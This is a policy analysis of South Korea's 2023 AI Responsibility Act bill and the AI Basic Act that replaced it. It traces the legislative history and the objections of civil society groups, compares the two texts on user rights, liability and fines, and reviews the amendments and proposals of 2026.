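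In an interview with The Asia Business Daily, Kwon, a former minister for small businesses, gave a different reason for acting quickly. He said that having no rules created more uncertainty for companies than an imperfect law would. He compared AI to a kitchen knife, saying the state forbids stabbing people but doesn't control the technology for making knives. The comparison fits a scammer who misuses a chatbot better than it fits recruitment software that discriminates even when an employer uses it as intended, because in that case the fault is in the software.

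In April 2025, after the law had passed, the chairman of K-Internet, whose members include Naver, Kakao, Google Korea and Meta, called for a three-year delay to the law's regulations. Asia Economy's *K-Internet Chairman Calls for Postponement of AI Basic Act Regulations* quotes him as saying, "Regulation is not always the solution."

The groups replied that the harm had already begun, but their examples vary in quality. They said KB Kookmin Bank dismissed 240 call-centre workers at once in December 2023 after introducing AI, but none of the duties they proposed would have stopped a bank from replacing its staff. They also cited an industrial robot that crushed a worker to death in November 2023 after mistaking him for a box. That example is more relevant because the groups wanted developers to keep records, which investigators need to find out why a machine failed.

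Both sides accepted that the law would be incomplete at first. Bae and Kwon wanted to pass it anyway and improve it later, while the civil society groups saw no reason to rush a law that would barely restrain high-risk AI.

### The removal and return of "allow first, regulate later"

The groups say their objections got the "allow first, regulate later" clause removed from the merged framework bill before the 21st Assembly ended. Chang and colleagues report that the science ministry removed the clause and said it had listened to civil society. They also report that the ministry told companies in closed meetings that it had "minimally incorporated civil society's opposing views".

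The claim is plausible, but it rests on the groups' own account, and they weren't alone in opposing the clause. On 21 August 2023 the National Human Rights Commission, an independent state body, advised the Speaker of the Assembly to delete it and add human rights impact assessments. The assessments didn't follow, and neither did the stronger duties the groups had asked for.

The ministry then pressed for the bill to pass in time for the AI summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The day before the summit, Minbyun's digital information committee and other groups issued a joint statement calling for robust international rules to protect people's safety and human rights. The bill lapsed at the end of May, so the deletion never took legal effect. But it influenced later legislation, since the bill that all the People Power Party's lawmakers signed in the new Assembly also left the clause out.

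Two other bills brought it back in 2024. The four groups found it in Article 11 of Kim Seong-won's bill and Article 14 of Kim Woo-young's, and said they firmly opposed it. Shin & Kim list Kim Seong-won with the ruling party and Kim Woo-young with the opposition, so support for the idea crossed party lines. The groups had also praised the definitions in Kim Woo-young's bill, which again shows that their approval of a clause didn't mean they supported the whole bill.

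The groups didn't criticize Hwang's bill on this point, even though his 2023 version had let anyone develop or use AI by default. Either he had dropped that article by 2024, or the groups thought that a firm duty to restrict dangerous AI made the article acceptable.

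## What became of the bill, and how does the AI Basic Act compare?

The 2023 AI Responsibility Act bill lapsed when the 21st National Assembly ended on 29 May 2024, apparently without a committee vote. Hwang Hee introduced a bill of the same name in the next Assembly, which merged it with 18 others to make the AI Basic Act. Unlike the 2023 bill, the Act lets the government investigate and fine companies, but it has none of the bill's rules on compensation, mediation or users' access to data.

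### The lapse and the second bill

Digital Policy Alert's timeline for bill no. 2120353 has one entry, for the day Hwang introduced it. The database still describes the bill as "under deliberation", which stopped being true in May 2024. There is no sign that the bill-review subcommittee ever considered it.

The merged framework bill lapsed on the same day. Only one of the seven lawmakers behind it, Min Hyung-bae, had won a seat in the new Assembly, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Dangun Law Repeal Bills Also Fail*. The newspaper expected a replacement to take considerable time. Someone in the industry complained to the paper that companies might now launch services and then have to shut them down when regulation arrived. The complaint fits this bill poorly, since its best-known principle was to regulate later.

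The replacement took only seven months. Hwang's new bill, no. 2203235, seems to have been much the same as his old one. The clauses that the civil society groups' October 2024 opinion describes match the 2023 text, but the opinion doesn't cover the bill's provisions on compensation, copyright or state support for the industry, so he may have changed those. The new bill still had no rule on labelling AI-generated content, although six of the ten bills the groups compared it with had one.

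### How the Assembly merged 19 bills

By Shin & Kim's count, five of the 19 bills came from the ruling party, twelve came from the opposition, and two had sponsors from both sides. The OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies, also gives a total of 19.

When a committee merges bills, it writes a single "alternative" text. It can take clauses from any of the bills, change them or add new ones, so a bill can be part of the merger without any of its text appearing in the result. The Asia Business Daily reported objections in the judiciary committee to a fact-finding clause that had first appeared in the alternative. That clause is probably now Article 40, which lets the science minister investigate companies.

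The full Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024 by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* (2026). The government promulgated it on 21 January 2025 and gave companies a year to prepare.

### The two texts compared

The Act's article numbers below come mainly from DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a law firm's guide, and CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a translation by a Georgetown University research centre. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's list of article headings, KLRI (2026), confirms that the amended Act has no article on damages or mediation.

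| | AI Responsibility Act bill (2023) | AI Basic Act (as amended, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Covered systems | High-risk AI in seven fields, if a decree names it (Art. 2(4)) | High-impact AI in ten listed areas, plus any a decree adds (Art. 2(4)); generative AI (Art. 2(5)); high-performance AI (Art. 32) |
| Notice to users | In advance, for high-risk AI (Art. 20(2)) | In advance, for high-impact and generative AI (Art. 31(1)); labels on generated content (Art. 31(2)–(3)) |
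| Explanation | Users may request one (Art. 21(1)) | Affected persons may request one, as far as feasible (Art. 3(2)) |
| Objection or refusal | Users may do either (Art. 21(1)) | No such right (Arts. 1–43) |
| Access to data | Users may request data, and a government committee may order disclosure (Art. 21(3)–(6)) | No such right (Arts. 1–43) |
| Developers' duties | Risk assessment, records, human supervision, cybersecurity (Art. 19) | Check whether the system is high-impact (Art. 33); manage risks, protect users, supervise, document (Art. 34) |
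| Deploying businesses' duties | Monitor the system, notify users, explain serious dangers (Art. 20) | Arts. 33 and 34 as for developers; notify users (Art. 31(1)); try to assess effects on basic rights (Art. 35) |
| Liability for damage | Compensation for breaches, with five defences (Art. 22) | No article on damages (Arts. 1–43) |
| Mediation | Committee under the science ministry (Arts. 23–32) | None (Arts. 1–43) |
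| Fines | None (Arts. 1–34) | Up to 30 million won (Art. 43(1)) |
| Supervisor | Science ministry plans policy (Art. 18); no general power to investigate companies (Arts. 1–34) | Science minister investigates and issues orders (Art. 40) |

The main difference is that Hwang's bill relied on users to act when something went wrong, by asking for data, applying for mediation or suing, while the Act relies on the science ministry. A good law would probably rely on both, because individuals rarely sue over small losses and a ministry can't look into every complaint.

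The Act covers more than Hwang's bill in some areas and less in others. Its list includes medical devices, nuclear facilities, student assessment and decisions by public bodies. It includes biometric systems only when the authorities use them for criminal investigations or arrests, and has no separate entry for immigration. The Act's ten areas apply without a decree, unlike Hwang's seven fields.

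The AI Basic Act gives affected persons a right to an explanation, which avoids the problem the civil society groups found with the word "users" in Hwang's bill. But the right appears in the article on basic principles, and a company cannot be fined for ignoring a request. The minister can enforce only the related duty in Article 34 to have a plan for explaining high-impact systems.

In the earlier example, a bank refuses a customer a loan after an AI system has scored her, and we assume here that the bank counts as an AI business. Loan assessment is on the Act's list, so the bank must tell her in advance that it is using high-impact AI. She can ask for an explanation whether or not a rejected applicant is a "user". If no human took part in the decision, she may also have rights under Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act.

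But the AI Basic Act doesn't entitle her to the data behind her score, and there is no mediation committee to hear her case. If she complains to the ministry and it finds that the bank managed its risks badly, the ministry can order the bank to improve. She would still have to sue under the general law to recover her own loss, and the Act has no clause like Hwang's Article 22, which would have made the bank's breach a ground for compensation.

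The fines are also small, at most about US$20,000. A company can be fined immediately only for failing to give advance notice or, for some foreign companies, failing to appoint a Korean representative. For poor risk management, the minister must first investigate and issue an order. The company is fined only if it disobeys, so it could neglect the duty until the ministry noticed, then comply and pay nothing.

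### Did Hwang's bill shape the Act?

Hwang's bill probably had little influence on the Act. Most of what the two share also appeared in other bills, and most of what was unique to Hwang's is missing from the Act.

Article 34 of the Act sets duties for high-impact AI that cover risk management, explanation, user protection, human supervision, documentation and anything else the national AI committee decides. The civil society groups' opinion quotes almost the same six items from Article 28 of Jeong Jeom-sik's bill and cites similar lists in seven other bills. Article 19 of Hwang's bill also covers human supervision and records but is otherwise quite different. The Act's high-impact areas also follow Jeong's list nearly item by item, with student assessment added.

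The AI Basic Act separates developers from businesses that deploy AI, as Hwang's bill did, but so did the bills from Ahn Cheol-soo and Kwon Chil-seung. The Act's definition of AI is also close to Hwang's, though most of the bills used nearly the same words.

Among the 11 bills the groups compared, only Hwang's had specific rights for users of high-risk AI or a mediation committee. If the science committee had drawn heavily on his bill, one would expect the Act to include these clauses. But the Act has only the right to an explanation, with a feasibility limit much like the one in Jeong's bill. The merger also included eight bills that the groups hadn't compared, which could only add possible sources for the clauses the Act shares with Hwang's.

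None of the 11 bills penalized breaches of high-risk duties, so the Act's fines must have come from another bill or from the committee's own drafting.

Somebody on the committee may still have argued for a clause by citing Hwang. Minutes or a committee report could show that, but none of the published accounts of the merger traces a clause to his bill.

### The Act in force

The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, together with an enforcement decree that fills in the details. The Asia Business Daily reported that the draft decree of November 2025 gave the government 30 days to tell a business whether its system was high-impact. The draft also required operators of high-impact AI to publish their main safety measures, apart from trade secrets.

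Before the Act took effect, the government said it would delay fines for at least a year. The penalties are therefore largely untested, and it is too early to judge whether they change what companies do.

The Assembly had already amended the Act by then. An amendment of 31 December 2025 renamed the national AI committee, defined training data and strengthened protection for "AI-vulnerable groups" in impact assessments, according to DLA Piper. Further rules took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). Under these rules, public institutions are to consider AI products and services first when buying, and vulnerable groups receive support. In October, Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026) reported that an amendment on sharing AI training data built with public money had passed. None of these changes deals with compensation.

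### Do hospitals escape the Act?

The Act's duties fall on businesses that develop AI or offer AI products and services, not on users, whom Shin & Kim describe as those who receive such products or services. This exemption makes sense for someone using a translation app, but a "user" can also be an organisation with power over other people.

If a hospital that buys software to read scans counts as a user, the Act doesn't require it to tell patients that AI helped with their diagnosis. The developer has to notify its user, which is the hospital rather than the patient. The civil society groups raised a similar case in October 2024, when they warned that the pending bills didn't make clear whether such a hospital was a business or a user.

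Whether a hospital that uses AI counts as a deploying business under the AI Basic Act depends on whether treatment that relies on AI is itself an AI service. DLA Piper describes deploying businesses as those that offer AI products or services using AI developed by others, and a hospital could argue that it provides medical care, not AI services. Hwang's 2023 bill covered anyone who "provides products or services using artificial intelligence", which a hospital would have found harder to avoid. The groups had doubts about that wording too, and preferred Kim Woo-young's bill, which defined an "operator" as anyone running an AI system for their own work or services.

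The exclusion of users seems too broad for organisations that use high-impact AI on other people, because some safeguards are only possible where the system is used. A developer can't tell a patient that AI was involved or make a radiologist check the software's reading. There is still a reasonable case for leaving users out, since most organisations that buy AI can't inspect or change it, and a hospital can already be liable for negligent treatment. According to a ZDNet Korea headline, the definition of deployers was already one of the subjects under review by late March 2026, two months after the Act took effect.

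### Does the Act burden industry?

Other critics think the Act asks too much of companies. In *통합적 접근의 명암* (2025), Sejin Kim and Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, praised the Act's support for data infrastructure, industrial clusters and training as a possible model for other countries. But they argued that its regulatory part misdiagnosed the risks of AI, and that its computing thresholds, labelling rules and high-impact designations create paperwork without making companies truly accountable.

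They also objected that the Act defines AI too broadly. The civil society groups had made the same complaint about the bills, pointing out that ordinary software could translate text long before neural networks. The complaint is less serious for the final Act because its main duties apply to "AI systems", which Article 2 defines more narrowly by their autonomy and adaptability.

Kim and Omaar have a point about accountability, since a company can produce every required document and still harm people. But this also supports a compensation rule like Hwang's Article 22. Removing the paperwork alone would reduce companies' work without giving them any more reason to avoid harm.

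The Act's overall burden looks modest. KLRI's headings show 17 articles on developing AI technology and the industry, compared with 10 on ethics and trustworthiness. Some of those 10 provide for voluntary measures. This fits Yang's view that the Act mixes European and American approaches but leans towards promotion.

Uncertainty may be a bigger problem for companies than the duties themselves. Six months after the Act took effect, Edaily reported that businesses still worried about how to tell whether a system was high-impact. In another headline, from the end of March, ZDNet Korea reported that weekly enquiries to the Act's support desk had dropped to a third. Companies may have understood the rules by then, or the delay in fines may have made their questions less urgent.

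### The July 2026 bill and other proposed changes

On 20 July 2026, lawmakers introduced a bill to add human rights protections and a ban on discrimination to the Act. The bill is most likely still pending, since the current Assembly sits until May 2028 and there is no sign of a vote. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending AI Basic Act to establish human rights protections* lists it as "under deliberation", but this is weak evidence because the database gives Hwang's lapsed bill the same label.

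DLA Piper notes that the AI Basic Act has no clear rule on fairness or unlawful bias and leaves these issues to non-binding ethics guidelines. Hwang's 2023 bill did include a weak principle against discrimination.

The July bill is competing with other proposals to amend the Act. Lawmakers introduced nine amendments between 22 June and 3 August, according to Ahn Se-jun's *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (2026), and seven of them had reached the science committee by 7 August. Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party wanted to class AI that assigns work or manages staff as high-impact. Kim Woo-young wanted to exempt simple edits, such as colour correction, from the labelling rules.

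Other proposals would give individuals more rights through separate laws. In September, Cha Ji-ho of the Democratic Party and eleven other lawmakers introduced a bill that would let people ask for an explanation or review of an AI decision. ZDNet Korea's *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의* (2026) describes the bill as a supplement to the AI Basic Act, which the bill's sponsors thought focused too much on industry, technology and safety.

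The question of who pays for harm has also returned. The Korea Media Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and online services, is planning a law to protect users of AI services. Researchers presented an outline on 30 November 2026, and Seo Hyo-bin covered the event in *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽* (2026). Under one proposal, the law would presume a company negligent if its AI agent caused damage by acting without the user's confirmation.

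Kim Ha-na, a lawyer at the event, wanted to go further. She argued that bereaved parents can hardly prove that a chatbot company was at fault for a teenager's death, so users should have a right to chat records and companies should carry the burden of proof. Hwang's 2023 bill combined similar measures. Industry representatives worried about overlapping rules and about service providers becoming liable for model features that only the developer can change.

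Government support for a separate law may be hard to get. On 6 November, the National AI Strategy Committee decided that ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones, according to Kim Dong-won in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* (2026). The committee counted 477 bills mentioning AI in the first 29 months of the current Assembly, compared with 170 in the whole previous Assembly. It wants to clarify companies' existing duties rather than add new ones, but would allow quick legislation where AI misuse threatens life or basic rights and existing laws can't deal with it.

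The science ministry is also preparing its own revision of the Act. It set up a 50-member study group in March, with separate panels for legal scholars, industry and civil society, and a smaller group began drafting clauses in September. The ministry planned to pursue the changes in the last quarter of 2026. An official told ZDNet Korea that the drafters may offer two versions of a clause where the panels disagree sharply.
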